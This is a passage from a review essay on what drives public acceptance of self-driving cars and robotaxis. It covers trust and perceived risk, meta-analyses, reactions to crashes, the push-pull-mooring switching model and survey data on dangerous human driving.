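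Perceived risk includes safety risk, the chance that the car will hurt someone, and privacy risk, the chance that the operator will misuse or leak data about passengers, such as where they go and when. *Factors Influencing Consumer Willingness to Use AI-Driven Autonomous Taxis* (2024) describes these as the public's two most important concerns, but they don't seem to influence intention equally. Kenesei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fear of poor performance reduced people's intention to use self-driving cars, while fear for their privacy had no significant effect. Perhaps people who already carry a phone feel they have little privacy left to lose. The lack of an average effect may also reflect differences between groups. In *The impact of privacy risk perception on initial trust in autonomous vehicle*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that professionals and non-professionals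 responded differently to privacy risk.

### How trust might lead to intention

Researchers usually draw three routes from trust to intention. People who trust a car expect more benefit from it, since a car they don't dare to ride in is of little use to them. They also see less risk in it. Finally, trust may raise intention directly. With every variable in standard deviations, the model is:

usefulness = a × trust + other terms

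perceived risk = −b × trust + other terms

intention = c × trust + d × usefulness − e × perceived risk + other terms

The total effect of trust on intention is then c + a × d + b × e.

In Kenesei and colleagues' model, usefulness, ease of use, practical support and social influence all affect trust, trust reduces perceived risk, and perceived risk reduces intention to use a self-driving car. The model has no direct path from trust to intention, so trust can affect intention only by making the car seem less risky. The coefficient from trust to risk was −0.779 and the one from risk to intention was −0.098, so the total effect of trust on intention was −0.779 × −0.098 ≈ 0.076. The direct effect of usefulness on intention was much larger, at 0.571. Usefulness also had a strong effect on trust (0.883), but only about a tenth of its total effect on intention came through trust and risk.

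These numbers fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that trust and perceived risk play a central role. Yet trust had the highest correlation with intention of any construct in the survey, at 0.831, compared with 0.811 for usefulness. A regression of intention on trust and usefulness alone, calculated from the published correlations, gives coefficients of about 0.51 for trust and 0.40 for usefulness. The same survey answers can therefore make trust look like the strongest predictor or a minor one, depending on whether the researchers include a direct path from trust to intention in their model.

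Researchers also disagree about whether trust or perceived risk comes first. Kenesei and colleagues assume that trust lowers perceived risk, while the study of autonomous taxis cites research suggesting that lower perceived risk raises trust. Both are plausible, since a good safety record may lead people to trust a company, and people who already trust it may see less risk without checking its record.

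### What the pooled studies found

A single survey of Hungarians, half of them aged 21 or younger, is weak evidence about the general public. Four meta-analyses have pooled many such surveys.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) added trust and perceived risk to the technology-acceptance model in *What drives people to use automated vehicles?* and fitted the extended model to data from 36 studies. They used meta-analytic structural equation modelling, which averages the correlation between each pair of constructs across the studies that measured both, then uses these averages to estimate the strength of each relationship in the model. Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness and perceived risk, and ease of use contributed least.

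*Early bird catches the worm!* (Gopinath and Narayanamurthy, 2022) pooled 65 studies with 37,076 participants and identified six critical predictors of intention: usefulness, attitude, trust, safety, enjoyment and social influence. *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles* (Kaye, Somoray and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 articles about privately used cars at Level 3 or above and pooled the simple correlations. *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2025), the most recent and largest of the four, combined a meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20 in-depth interviews.

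| Review | Trust | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 36 studies | Strongest predictor | Second | Weakest predictor |
| Kaye and colleagues, 35 articles | Positive correlation with intention | Positive correlation with attitudes and intention | Positive correlation with attitudes and intention |
| Gopinath and Narayanamurthy, 65 studies | One of six critical predictors | One of six | Not among the six |
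| Chen and colleagues, 107 studies | Significant | Significant | Weak |

All four sources found that trust and usefulness matter. They seem to disagree about ease of use, partly because their methods differ. Kaye and colleagues report correlations, which include everything ease of use shares with the other constructs, while Zhang and colleagues report what ease of use adds once those constructs are accounted for. In the Hungarian survey, the correlation between ease of use and intention was 0.496, but the coefficient for ease of use was only 0.095 with the other constructs in the model, so both reviews could be right.

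The results also differ by level of automation. Zhang and colleagues found that ease of use was significant for partly automated cars but not for fully automated ones, perhaps because passengers in fully automated cars have nothing to operate. Perceived risk was significant only for fully automated cars. Someone with a steering wheel may expect to be able to prevent a crash, while a robotaxi passenger must rely on the software.

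Ownership may matter for a similar reason. Gopinath and Narayanamurthy found that several relationships varied with automation level, vehicle ownership and culture. Kaye and colleagues included only privately used cars and found that perceived behavioural control, the feeling of having the means and ability to use one, had a positive pooled correlation with intention, while Chen and colleagues found that its effect was weak. A buyer has to pay for the car, insure it and learn to use it, so feeling able to do so may matter more to buyers than to passengers.

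The effect of culture is harder to isolate. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, perceived risk was significant in American samples but not in European or Asian ones, and in middle-aged but not young samples. But these groups may overlap. If American researchers asked about fully automated cars more often than others did, the effects of region and automation level could be the same effect. Trust ranked first among the factors in every subgroup, so that result doesn't depend on how the studies are divided.

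Three of the four reviews date from 2021 and 2022, so they pool answers from people who had almost never been able to ride in a robotaxi. Chen and colleagues confirm that trust and usefulness matter but add factors missing from the older models, including a perceived loss of autonomy and a loss of personal control. These differ from perceived risk, because a person may believe that the car drives more safely than they do and still dislike having no say in how it drives. Chen and colleagues also add informational social influence, meaning that people treat others' views as evidence about the car rather than as pressure to conform.

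Newer work has not settled the order of the constructs either. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same method as Zhang and colleagues to 40 studies of AI in general. They found usefulness influenced acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. This supports the order Kenesei and colleagues chose, although a chatbot's errors are rarely as dangerous as a self-driving car's.

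Pooling studies reduces the error from small samples but doesn't correct a flaw the studies share. Of the 35 articles that Kaye and colleagues reviewed, 31 measured acceptance through self-reports. If people's general liking for the cars inflates the correlations in each survey, it also inflates the average.

### Age, gender and knowledge

Survey results conflict on who accepts self-driving cars. Park and colleagues cite one study in which women and older people had more positive views, and several in which younger people were more willing to use the cars. These differences roughly cancel out in the pooled data. Kaye and colleagues found no significant relationship between age and attitudes, intention or willingness to use the cars.

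Age and gender also added very little to the 17-country model of Level 3 cars, but the attitudes in that model may already reflect differences between these groups. Aasvik and colleagues avoided this problem by also running regressions without attitudes. They surveyed 1,250 Norwegians in June 2025 about shared self-driving vehicles, which pick up several passengers along the way. Age, gender, commuting time, use of public transport, interest in technology and having seen a self-driving vehicle together explained only 4.5% of the variance in intention, and neither age nor gender was significant.

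Interest in technology was the strongest of these predictors, with a coefficient of 0.22. It may explain some of the apparent difference between men and women. Women in the sample trusted the vehicles slightly more than men with the same interest in technology did (0.06), whereas men are often more optimistic in surveys that don't account for this interest. Kenesei and colleagues found that holding a driving licence had no significant effect on trust, perceived risk or intention.

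Pooling results across studies, Kaye and colleagues found that people who know more about automated vehicles intend to use them less. This contradicts the common view that people reject the cars because they don't understand them. It also contradicts individual studies described in *A multi-level model on automated vehicle acceptance (MAVA)* (2019), a review of 124 studies. In one, only 32.5% of participants knew that fully automated cars would have no steering wheel, and those with more knowledge held more positive beliefs. In another, participants given positive information were more willing to ride than those given negative information or none, except for Indian women.

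One explanation is that "knowledge" covers several things. Park and colleagues count familiarity as knowledge, while other researchers might test facts or ask how much people have heard, which may well be bad. After news of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, a consulting firm's surveys found that more Americans were aware of self-driving technology and slightly fewer were interested in it. If many people learn about the cars from crashes, greater awareness will go with lower intention to use them. Informed people may also know more about what the cars still can't do. A pooled correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that teaching people about the cars would put them off.

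Seeing the cars may not help much either. In the Norwegian survey, people who had seen a self-driving vehicle in traffic were slightly less keen (a coefficient of −0.09 on intention), although Aasvik and colleagues discuss the result as though they were keener. Norway's early trials mostly used small shuttles that ran on short routes at no more than 15 kilometres an hour, which may have left people unimpressed.

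### Does trust explain acceptance or restate it?

Trust explains very little about why people accept self-driving cars if "I can trust such a vehicle" and "I would try this service" express the same favourable opinion. The overlap between constructs in the Level 3 surveys gives some reason to suspect this, and trust seems to overlap with other constructs too. In the Hungarian model, the other constructs accounted for 94.6% of the variance in trust. The paper's correlation table implies a lower figure, about 72%, but even that leaves little that is distinct to trust.

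Aasvik and colleagues tested the question in a registered report, for which reviewers approve the research plan before data collection. They measured trust, usefulness and "social comfort", or how people feel about sharing a small vehicle with strangers. They compared two models. In one, the three constructs predicted intention separately. In the other, all three reflected a single general acceptance factor, and only that factor predicted intention.

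The two models fitted almost equally well, with the same values on all four of the usual measures of fit. The general factor in the second model had a coefficient of 0.962 on intention, so it accounted for about 93% of the variance. A formal test slightly favoured the model with separate constructs (p = 0.025), and Aasvik and colleagues therefore concluded that people judge trustworthiness and usefulness separately. That is a reasonable interpretation of the test, but a factor that predicts intention almost perfectly is hard to distinguish from intention itself, and the other model's small advantage doesn't remove that concern.

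In the model with separate constructs, usefulness was the strongest predictor and trust came second, the reverse of the order that Zhang and colleagues found. Aasvik and colleagues point out that trust and usefulness are so closely correlated that the choice of statistical method can affect how much each one seems to contribute. Park and colleagues, who surveyed 2,000 South Koreans in July 2019, report knowledge, perceived risk and "image" (the good or bad feelings the technology evokes) among the factors that influence acceptance, but not trust. Image may overlap with trust in the same way and account for what trust would otherwise have explained. Their trust questions were also about AI-based robots in general, so they may not have captured trust in cars.

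An experiment can test whether trust causes acceptance better than a survey can. If trust does cause acceptance, raising it should raise people's intention to use the car, even if nothing else about the car changes. Aasvik and colleagues gave a random half of their respondents a short text saying that the vehicles had been thoroughly tested, obeyed traffic rules and had the authorities' approval. The other half read a neutral text about a modern travel experience. The researchers also varied texts about usefulness and social comfort in the same way, producing eight groups.

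The text about testing and approval raised trust by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other two texts had no significant effect. Intention to use the service did not differ significantly between people who had read all three favourable texts and people who had read none (307 people in total, p = 0.33). This does not rule out an effect of trust on intention. Even if intention had risen by as much as trust, the change would have been about a tenth of a standard deviation, which a comparison of two groups of about 150 people would usually miss. The experiment does show that a few reassuring sentences hardly affect trust, at least in Norway, where trust in the authorities is already high.

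Real experience can change trust more. The 2019 review describes a study in which first experiencing highly automated driving increased people's trust and acceptance. Aasvik and colleagues report that some trials of slow shuttles lowered both trust and willingness to use the service, probably because the technology seemed immature. Trust and acceptance moved together each time, which could mean that trust causes acceptance or that both reflect whether people liked the ride. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change trust substantially while keeping the ride the same, for example by showing some passengers a strong independent safety record after identical trips.

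### Before and after a crash

A publicised crash makes self-driving cars seem more dangerous without changing how much time they would save, so it is a natural test of how perceived risk affects acceptance. Pollsters have sometimes asked the same questions shortly before and after such a crash.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla crash killed a driver who was using the car's driver-assistance system. The crash became national news on 30 June. Fortune (2016) reports that the consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July and compared the results with a similar survey from six weeks earlier, before the news. Interest in self-driving cars fell by about three percentage points, which is close to what sampling error alone could produce, while awareness of the technology rose by about ten. Boston Consulting Group found at about the same time that opinion had not changed significantly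 over the previous year.

The reaction was larger in 2018, after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Korosec (2018) reports in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* that the share of US drivers who told AAA they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash. The rise is well beyond sampling error. However, the share had been 78% in early 2017, so it had fallen by 15 points within a year before it rose by ten. AAA's question also combines perceived risk with willingness to ride, so it can't show whether a change in one caused a change in the other.

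On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company took all 950 of its cars off American roads. According to Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023), state officials also accused Cruise of failing to disclose everything about the collision. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November.

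Quartz linked this collision and others to an AAA survey in which 91% of US drivers did not trust self-driving vehicles. The timing only weakly supports the link, because the big jump in fear in AAA's surveys came between 2022 and 2023, before the collision. *But Americans still don't trust driverless cars* (Barrett, 2023) was already describing public distrust of Cruise and its rivals in April 2023. In the first AAA survey after the collision, in 2024, slightly fewer drivers were afraid than the year before. About a quarter of the drivers were unsure rather than afraid, and the 91% includes them.

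A national survey taken months later could easily miss a short-lived reaction, or one confined to San Francisco. Testa, Ciacci and colleagues studied the more immediate response in *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, analysing 433 public replies to the 29 posts Cruise published on X between the collision and June 2024. Software that scores words from a fixed list classed 58.9% of the replies as positive and 21.3% as negative, and trust was the most common emotion. Nearly two thirds of the replies came on two days, 24 and 27 October, when Cruise had lost its permits.

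This is weak evidence that the public forgave the company. People who reply to a robotaxi firm's posts are probably more interested in the technology than most, and Testa and colleagues had no replies from before the collision for comparison. A word list can also count a demand for honesty as an expression of trust. Park and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which people who had been positive about self-driving cars stopped posting about their advantages after a crash. If the same happened here, the most disappointed supporters would be missing from the sample.

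People who lost trust after the Cruise case may have lost it in the company, the technology or both. Cruise's troubles grew partly from what it had told officials as well as from how its car drove. In the Norwegian survey, the question about whether developers care about passengers' safety fitted the trust scale less well than the questions about the vehicle, which suggests that people judge the company partly independently of the car. Some replies to Cruise praised its competitor Waymo. A person could therefore lose all trust in Cruise and still be willing to ride in another company's robotaxi, which a survey about "self-driving cars" would not detect.

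## The push-pull-mooring model

Technology-acceptance models largely leave out the alternatives to self-driving cars, such as taxis with human drivers, even when trust and perceived risk are added. The push-pull-mooring model (PPM) compares the new option with the one people already use. Push factors are faults of the present option that drive people away, and pull factors are attractions of the new one. Mooring factors are personal and social circumstances, such as habit or the expense and effort of changing, that make switching harder or easier.

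### From migrants to customers

The model began as an explanation of why people move from one place to another. In 1885, the geographer Ernst Ravenstein used the 1881 British census to propose a set of "laws of migration", and in 1889 he extended them with data from more than twenty countries. He listed oppressive laws, heavy taxes and an unattractive climate among the reasons people leave, but judged that the wish to become better off caused more migration than any of these.

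Lee (1966), in *A Theory of Migration*, found that thousands of later studies had added few generalizations to Ravenstein's, and sorted the causes of a move into four groups: factors at the origin, factors at the destination, obstacles in between, and personal factors. The paper became one of the most cited in its field, as Lisitsyn, Stepanov and Orlova (2023) note in a critique of the theory. In Lee's account, every place has features that attract people, repel them or leave them indifferent, and one feature can do all three. Good schools attract parents, repel childless homeowners who pay taxes for them, and make no difference to a single person without taxable property. Lee gave no formula, but the argument amounts roughly to this rule:

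a person moves if (D⁺ − D⁻) − (O⁺ − O⁻) > inertia + obstacles

D⁺ and D⁻ are the good and bad points of the destination, and O⁺ and O⁻ are those of the origin. The obstacles include distance, the cost of moving one's belongings, immigration laws and, in Lee's day, the Berlin Wall. Because of inertia, a small advantage isn't enough to make people move even when there are no obstacles.

Lee observed that people decide whether to move based on how they perceive the two places, accurately or not. Lee also noted that they know the place they live in far better than the possible destination, since some of the destination's good and bad points become clear only after they arrive. Both observations apply well to robotaxis. A person who takes a taxi every week knows what taxis are like but has to guess about robotaxis until they try one.

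Lee's personal factors affect how much reason a person needs to move. Some people need compelling reasons, while for others "little provocation or promise suffices". A bad landlord might drive out one tenant but not another. Later researchers, including Bruce Moon in 1995, called such personal and social ties "moorings". Moorings can discourage or encourage a move. Family ties keep a person at home if the family lives there, but make it easier to leave if a sister has already moved to the new city.

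In *"Migrating" to New Service Providers* (2005), Bansal, Taylor and St. James applied the model to survey answers from about 700 consumers on switching car mechanics and hairdressers. The push factors were low quality, satisfaction, value, trust and commitment, along with high prices. The pull factor was the attractiveness of competitors. The mooring factors included switching costs, disapproval from other people and a dislike of variety. All three forces directly affected the intention to switch, and some mooring factors also changed how strongly the others affected it. The model outperformed an alternative. Marx (2025), in *The push-pull-mooring model of consumer service switching*, reports that their model explained 68% of the variance in intention when the factors were grouped into three overall forces, and 61% when each factor was linked to intention separately.

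Nykänen (2014) points out in *Synthesis of Consumer Switching Research* that Lee's theory allowed for good and bad points at both the origin and the destination, while the marketing version defines push as the bad points of the present service (O⁻) and pull as the good points of the new one (D⁺). What people like about their present service (O⁺) and what they fear about the new one (D⁻) have no category of their own, so researchers either leave them out or count them as mooring. Nykänen also objects to the word "mooring" because it suggests something that only holds people back. Most researchers seem to have understood it that way, although its definition also includes things that encourage switching.

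DAlessandro (2018), in *Push pull Factors in migration to regional areas*, proposed using ideas from research on switching service providers, such as value for money and "bill shock", to explain why people move to the regions. This would apply the marketing version of the model to migration, the model's original subject.

### The model as one equation

With every variable in standard deviations and mooring scored so that higher means a stronger barrier, the model is:

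intention to switch = a × push + b × pull − c × mooring + d × (push × mooring) + e × (pull × mooring) + error

The first three terms add up separately, as in any regression. The two products are *interaction terms*, which let the strength of one factor depend on the level of another. Collecting the terms that contain pull gives:

effect of pull = b + e × mooring

If b is 0.40 and e is −0.15, then for a customer with average ties to the current service (a score of 0), one more standard deviation of pull is associated with 0.40 higher intention to switch. The difference is only 0.25 when ties are one standard deviation stronger than average, and 0.55 when they are one standard deviation weaker. The interaction terms represent Lee's idea that some people need more reason to move than others. They do so only approximately, because Lee described a threshold that people either cross or don't, while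 intention rises smoothly in the equation.

Many studies omit the interaction terms, which leaves an ordinary regression with its predictors grouped as push, pull or mooring factors. The grouping does not affect the results, since a predictor has the same coefficient whether the researcher calls it a pull or a mooring factor. It matters only if the researcher combines the predictors in each group into a single score or uses the groups to decide which interactions to test.

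### What 148 studies of switching found

Marx searched for every quantitative study that had applied the model to consumers between January 2005 and September 2023, and found 148. They cover social networks, payment systems, online shopping, cloud storage and many other services, and use 382 different predictors in total. Switching costs were the most common, in 86 studies, followed by the attractiveness of the alternative in 67 and dissatisfaction in 53. Dissatisfaction was the most common push factor, yet only about a third of the studies included it.

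Researchers also sorted some common predictors differently, although Marx found that they agreed about those three. For example, Nykänen notes that two earlier studies treated the influence of friends as an attraction of the new service, although it comes from the customer's social circle and would be the same whatever the new service was like.

Marx fitted one model to the combined correlations from 107 of the studies, using a form of the meta-analytic method that Zhang and colleagues applied to self-driving cars. The studies varied too much for the model to include more than three predictors.

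| Predictor | Force | Pooled coefficient on intention to switch | Range of correlations with intention in single studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of the alternative | Pull | 0.418 | 0.060 to 0.924 |
| Dissatisfaction | Push | 0.229 | −0.190 to 0.680 |
| Switching costs | Mooring | −0.159 | −0.715 to 0.831 |

Together the three predictors explained 30% of the variance in intention. Pull was nearly twice as strong as push, which matches Ravenstein's judgement about migrants. But the effects varied so widely across studies that the averages are a poor guide to any particular service. In at least one study, people who saw higher switching costs were much keener to switch.

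The way researchers measure pull may also inflate its coefficient. The most cited scale, from Bansal and colleagues, includes the statement that competitors "would be better to do business with" than the current provider. A customer can agree because the competitor is good or because the current provider is bad, so the pull score partly measures push. Agreeing with the statement is also close to stating an intention to switch.

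In the model, intention alone explained 31% of the variance in whether people actually switched (its coefficient on behaviour was 0.557, and 0.557² ≈ 0.31). If push, pull and mooring affect behaviour only through intention, they explain about 30% of that 31%, or about 9% of the variance in behaviour. Only 15 of the samples included measures of both intention and behaviour.

Marx then checked whether the three effects varied with the type of study:

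- Attractiveness mattered less when people changed provider than when they changed technology (a difference of 0.093), and less when switching cost money (0.100).
- Dissatisfaction mattered more for information systems such as apps and websites (0.146), and more in samples made up mostly of students (0.135).
- Switching costs deterred people more in mostly student samples (0.185).

A robotaxi is a new technology, so the first result suggests that its attractions should matter more than those of a rival taxi firm, but the evidence for that result is weak. Marx tested 19 characteristics against three effects each, and only these five of the 57 tests were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three. Age, gender and whether the study took place in Asia made no significant difference. Marx also couldn't test whether switching costs weaken push and pull, because that requires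 the original answers rather than the published correlations. The largest review of the model therefore provides no evidence on these interactions, which are what most distinguish the model from an ordinary regression.

### Leaving ride-hailing for a robotaxi

In *Why Do Users Switch from Ride-Hailing to Robotaxi?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the model to people in four Chinese cities where robotaxis compete with human-driven ride-hailing services such as Didi. In March and April 2025, they recruited respondents through an online survey platform and with QR codes at robotaxi pick-up points and transport hubs. Respondents had to confirm that they had used both services in the past month. The researchers collected 1,600 questionnaires and kept 1,206 after removing the fastest tenth and those that failed attention checks. About 70% of the final sample were under 35.

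The survey measured six constructs with four statements each, which respondents rated from 1 to 7. The outcome combined three statements about replacing ride-hailing with robotaxis, including making them the respondent's main way of getting around. The statements in the table are shortened.

| Construct | Force | Example statement | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety | Push | I worry about saying the wrong thing to the driver | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.056 (not significant) |
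| Insecurity caused by the driver | Push | Unpredictable driver behaviour makes me worry about my safety | 0.114 | 0.193 | 0.085 |
| Perceived autonomy | Pull | Robotaxis give me a more private space | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.103 |
| Service reliability | Pull | Robotaxis can reliably complete the trip | 0.115 | 0.023 (not significant) | 0.168 |
| Habit | Mooring | Using ride-hailing has become a habit for me | −0.060 | −0.035 (not significant) | −0.071 (not significant) |
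| Perceived robotaxi risk | Mooring | I worry that a robotaxi could malfunction during a trip | −0.362 | −0.418 | −0.261 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of intention, even though every respondent had recently ridden in a robotaxi. Its correlation with intention was −0.541, so it would explain about 29% of the variance on its own, compared with 40% for all six constructs together. The two push factors and the two pull factors had almost equal coefficients, and habit hardly mattered.

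Liu and colleagues also tested four interactions. Perceived risk weakened the effects of autonomy (−0.131) and reliability (−0.120) on intention. For a respondent with an average level of worry about robotaxis, the effect of autonomy was 0.112. With one standard deviation more worry, it falls to practically nothing (0.112 − 0.131 = −0.019), and with one standard deviation less, it rises to 0.243. Reliability follows almost the same pattern. If these figures are right, advertising privacy and a smooth ride to nervous passengers will do little to raise their intention until their fear is reduced.

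Liu and colleagues expected regular users of ride-hailing to put up with bad drivers, but insecurity about drivers was more closely associated with switching among people with strong habits (an interaction of 0.070). They suggest that regular users meet more bad drivers and become more sensitive to them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that people with stronger habits felt somewhat safer with drivers (a correlation of −0.222 between habit and insecurity). The interaction between habit and social anxiety was not significant. The interaction between habit and insecurity was an unexpected result among four tests, so another study is needed to confirm it.

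#### Discomfort with drivers

The two push factors, social anxiety and insecurity, both concern the driver. Social anxiety is discomfort at being in a car with a stranger, including unease about small talk and fear of making a bad impression. Insecurity is the fear that the driver will be distracted, angry or unpredictable, though one of the survey statements used to measure it concerns smoking and smells. When asked about bad ride-hailing experiences, respondents most often mentioned dangerous driving, detours and uncomfortable remarks.

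The insecurity score may be a poor measure of how bad people's drivers actually are. One statement behind the score is that the respondent feels unsafe "if a driver shows emotional agitation or aggressive behavior". Almost anyone could agree with that, even someone whose drivers have always been polite, because it measures how people would react to a bad driver rather than how often they meet one.

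The two push factors and perceived robotaxi risk were more closely associated with switching among women than among men, while reliability was associated with it only among men. Liu and colleagues conclude that women are more sensitive to both kinds of risk, and advise companies to reassure women about safety and tell men about reliability. But a larger coefficient means that differences in worry among women go with larger differences in intention to switch, not that women worry more. The paper also compares group averages. If it subtracts women's scores from men's there, as it does in its table of coefficients, women were about a quarter of a standard deviation *less* worried about robotaxis than men, keener to switch by almost as much, and more worried about drivers. This would fit the Los Angeles survey in which more women rated driverless services safe from harassment than rated Uber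 or Lyft safe.

In *The quiet revolution in urban mobility*, Li, Chen and Jia (2026) studied the same switch but looked at personality instead of gender. Their push factors were safety and social anxiety, their pull factors technological advantages, policy support and social influence, and their mooring factors habit and perceived risk. They also found that push and pull factors encouraged switching and that habit and perceived risk discouraged it. Introverts were more sensitive to social anxiety and safety concerns and more likely to prefer robotaxis.

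The result is plausible, but introversion and social anxiety are easy to confuse. An introvert may prefer a quiet car, while a socially anxious passenger fears the driver's judgement. If introverts differ mainly in scoring higher on social anxiety, they would prefer robotaxis even if anxiety affected everyone equally, and introversion would predict little beyond what the anxiety score already does. If the same amount of anxiety makes an introvert more likely to switch than an extravert, introversion is a mooring factor in Lee's sense, since it changes how strongly anxiety pushes people to switch.

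#### Who and what is missing

Liu and colleagues surveyed only people who had used a robotaxi in the past month, so their results leave out people who refuse to try one and people who tried one and gave up. The survey describes how existing passengers divide their trips between two services. Its clear advantage over the Level 3 surveys is that respondents knew what they were rating. The highest overlap ratio between constructs was also far lower than in the 17-country study, at 0.658 (between perceived risk and intention). Experience may explain the lower overlap, as de Winter and Nordhoff expected, but so may the questionnaire, since 12 of its 27 statements were about ride-hailing rather than the new technology.

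The six constructs don't include price. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 robotaxi users, who had been drawn by low cost, recommendations and curiosity. They valued a greater sense of agency and consistent driving, which resemble Liu and colleagues' two pull factors, but complained about limited flexibility, too little information about what the car was doing, and worries about emergencies. Eighteen interviews can't show how common these motives and views are, but they suggest that some people start using robotaxis for reasons outside the six constructs and discover autonomy and consistency only during the ride.

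The survey also didn't ask what people like about human drivers. A driver can help with a suitcase, wait five minutes or drop a passenger around the corner from the address. In Lee's terms these are good points of the origin, and they may help explain why most people in the YouGov polls preferred a human driver at the same price.

### Switch from what?

Someone can answer in a technology-acceptance questionnaire that a robotaxi would be useful and still have no reason to stop using Didi. Liu and colleagues say earlier research made a "vacuum" assumption, treating people as though they had no way of getting around before the robotaxi arrived. In the push-pull-mooring model, the outcome is a switch from one particular service to another, so a researcher must first decide what people would be switching from.

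The predictors that belong in the model depend on how a person travels now. A taxi passenger might switch to avoid talking to drivers. Someone who drives to work may be tired of traffic and parking, but would give up control of the car. A bus passenger might dislike the waiting and crowding, but would pay more for a robotaxi. Liu and colleagues' results apply only to taxi passengers, although 54% of their respondents owned a car and may also have been replacing some of their own driving.

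The two models also make different predictions about what would affect the use of robotaxis. Suppose ride-hailing companies vet their drivers better, and rude or reckless drivers become rare. The push-pull-mooring model predicts that the intention to switch will fall, even though the robotaxi hasn't changed. A technology-acceptance model predicts a fall only if people now rate the robotaxi as less useful. They might, since "useful" can mean "more useful than what I have now", as with the relative advantage that Yuen and colleagues measured in Seoul. Liu and colleagues' autonomy scale includes a similar comparison in a statement about controlling the trip "without social pressure from a driver", so a passenger's dislike of drivers can raise both the push and pull scores.

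### How much of the model is new?

Much of the pull in these studies is perceived usefulness with a different label. Perceived usefulness appears in 19 of the 148 studies that Marx reviewed. To measure reliability, Liu and colleagues asked whether a robotaxi can take the passenger to the destination "safely and consistently", while Nordhoff and colleagues measured usefulness partly by whether a Level 3 car would get people to their destination more safely. Perceived autonomy is a better candidate for a new predictor because TAM does not cover privacy or freedom from company, but a researcher could add it to TAM as easily as others have added enjoyment or trust.

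The category assigned to perceived risk also matters little. In Lee's theory, the danger of a robotaxi would be a drawback of the destination, like a high crime rate in a city someone is thinking of moving to. Liu and colleagues call it a mooring factor because it holds people back, whereas Kenesei and colleagues put it in a UTAUT model, which has no mooring category. The coefficient of −0.362 would be the same in a regression without these categories. The finding that fear cancels out the attractions is more informative, but a researcher could get it from a technology-acceptance model by adding an interaction between usefulness and risk. Li and colleagues similarly treat social influence, a UTAUT variable, as a pull factor, a classification Nykänen had criticized years earlier.

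Both UTAUT2 and the push-pull-mooring model include habit, but the term means different things in each. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Using the Extended Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology*, applied an extended version of UTAUT to robotaxis with 2,048 respondents. In UTAUT2, habit means being used to the new technology, which makes people more likely to use it, while in the push-pull-mooring model it means being used to the old one, which makes them less likely to leave it. A model of robotaxi use could reasonably include both kinds of habit. Liu and colleagues found that the habit of using the old service had only a small effect, perhaps because people who already use both services have less of a habit to break.

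That leaves push as the main addition, and it adds only a little in the one robotaxi study with published figures. A regression calculated from Liu and colleagues' correlations explains about 40% of the variance in intention with all six constructs, and about 36% without the push constructs, social anxiety and insecurity. Removing only the pull constructs, autonomy and reliability, lowers the figure by about two percentage points, so push contributes slightly more than pull. Both contributions are small partly because the predictors overlap. People who were uneasy with drivers also tended to value a robotaxi's autonomy and to see less risk in it. The calculation also adds push to the model last, which gives the smallest estimate of its importance.

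Marx argues that the push-pull-mooring model predicts better than its rivals, partly by comparing pairs of studies. In two studies of cloud storage, for example, push-pull-mooring explained 59% of the variance and a model based on TAM explained 49%. But the studies differed in their respondents, questions and number of predictors, and any of these differences could account for the ten-point gap. The same reasoning would show that UTAUT2 is far better than either model, because it explained 83% in the 17-country study of Level 3 cars.

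A fair comparison would measure both sets of predictors in the same people. No study of self-driving cars seems to have done this with the full set of technology-acceptance constructs alongside push factors and old habits. Li and colleagues borrowed social influence, and Liu and colleagues included pull factors that resemble usefulness, but neither study measured usefulness and ease of use as such. Researchers could fit the technology-acceptance constructs first, then add habit and dissatisfaction with the present option, and test how much this improves predictions for people whose data were not used to fit the model. They could also give a random half of respondents a description of ride-hailing with worse drivers. If that half were keener on robotaxis than the other half but rated them no more useful, push would have an effect that usefulness can't explain.

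## Bad human driving as a push

For self-driving cars, the most obvious push factor is how other people drive. In their robotaxi survey, Liu and colleagues measured passengers' unease about their own taxi drivers. Unease about drivers in general could also push people who never take taxis towards self-driving cars. A parent who sees drivers texting outside the school every morning might conclude that a computer could hardly drive worse.

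### What Americans think of the driving around them

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults between 12 and 18 August 2024 for *Many Americans perceive a rise in dangerous driving* (2024). Of those surveyed, 49% said people in their community were driving less safely than five years earlier, and only 9% said more safely. People who drove at least once a week were more likely to see a decline than people who drove less often (51% against 36%).

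They had some reason to think so. About 36,100 people died on American roads in 2019, and more than 40,000 died each year from 2021 to 2023. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, cite a federal projection of 36,640 deaths for 2025, 6.7% fewer than in 2024. That implies about 39,300 deaths in 2024, still well above the 2019 level when Pew asked its question.

Zhang and Steinbach surveyed 2,699 active drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in July and August 2025. For the first time, the survey included questions about how other drivers in the neighbourhood usually behave. About 66% of respondents said others always or almost always drive too fast on freeways, and 59% said the same of using a phone at the wheel. But 49% said others always or almost always take extra care around pedestrians.

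Drivers who saw more risky driving around them than average were more likely to speed, tailgate and use a phone at the wheel themselves. Zhang and Steinbach think people copy their neighbours, though people who speed may also assume that everyone does. Either way, some of the people who report the most bad driving may not mind it much, so it may do little to push them towards self-driving cars.

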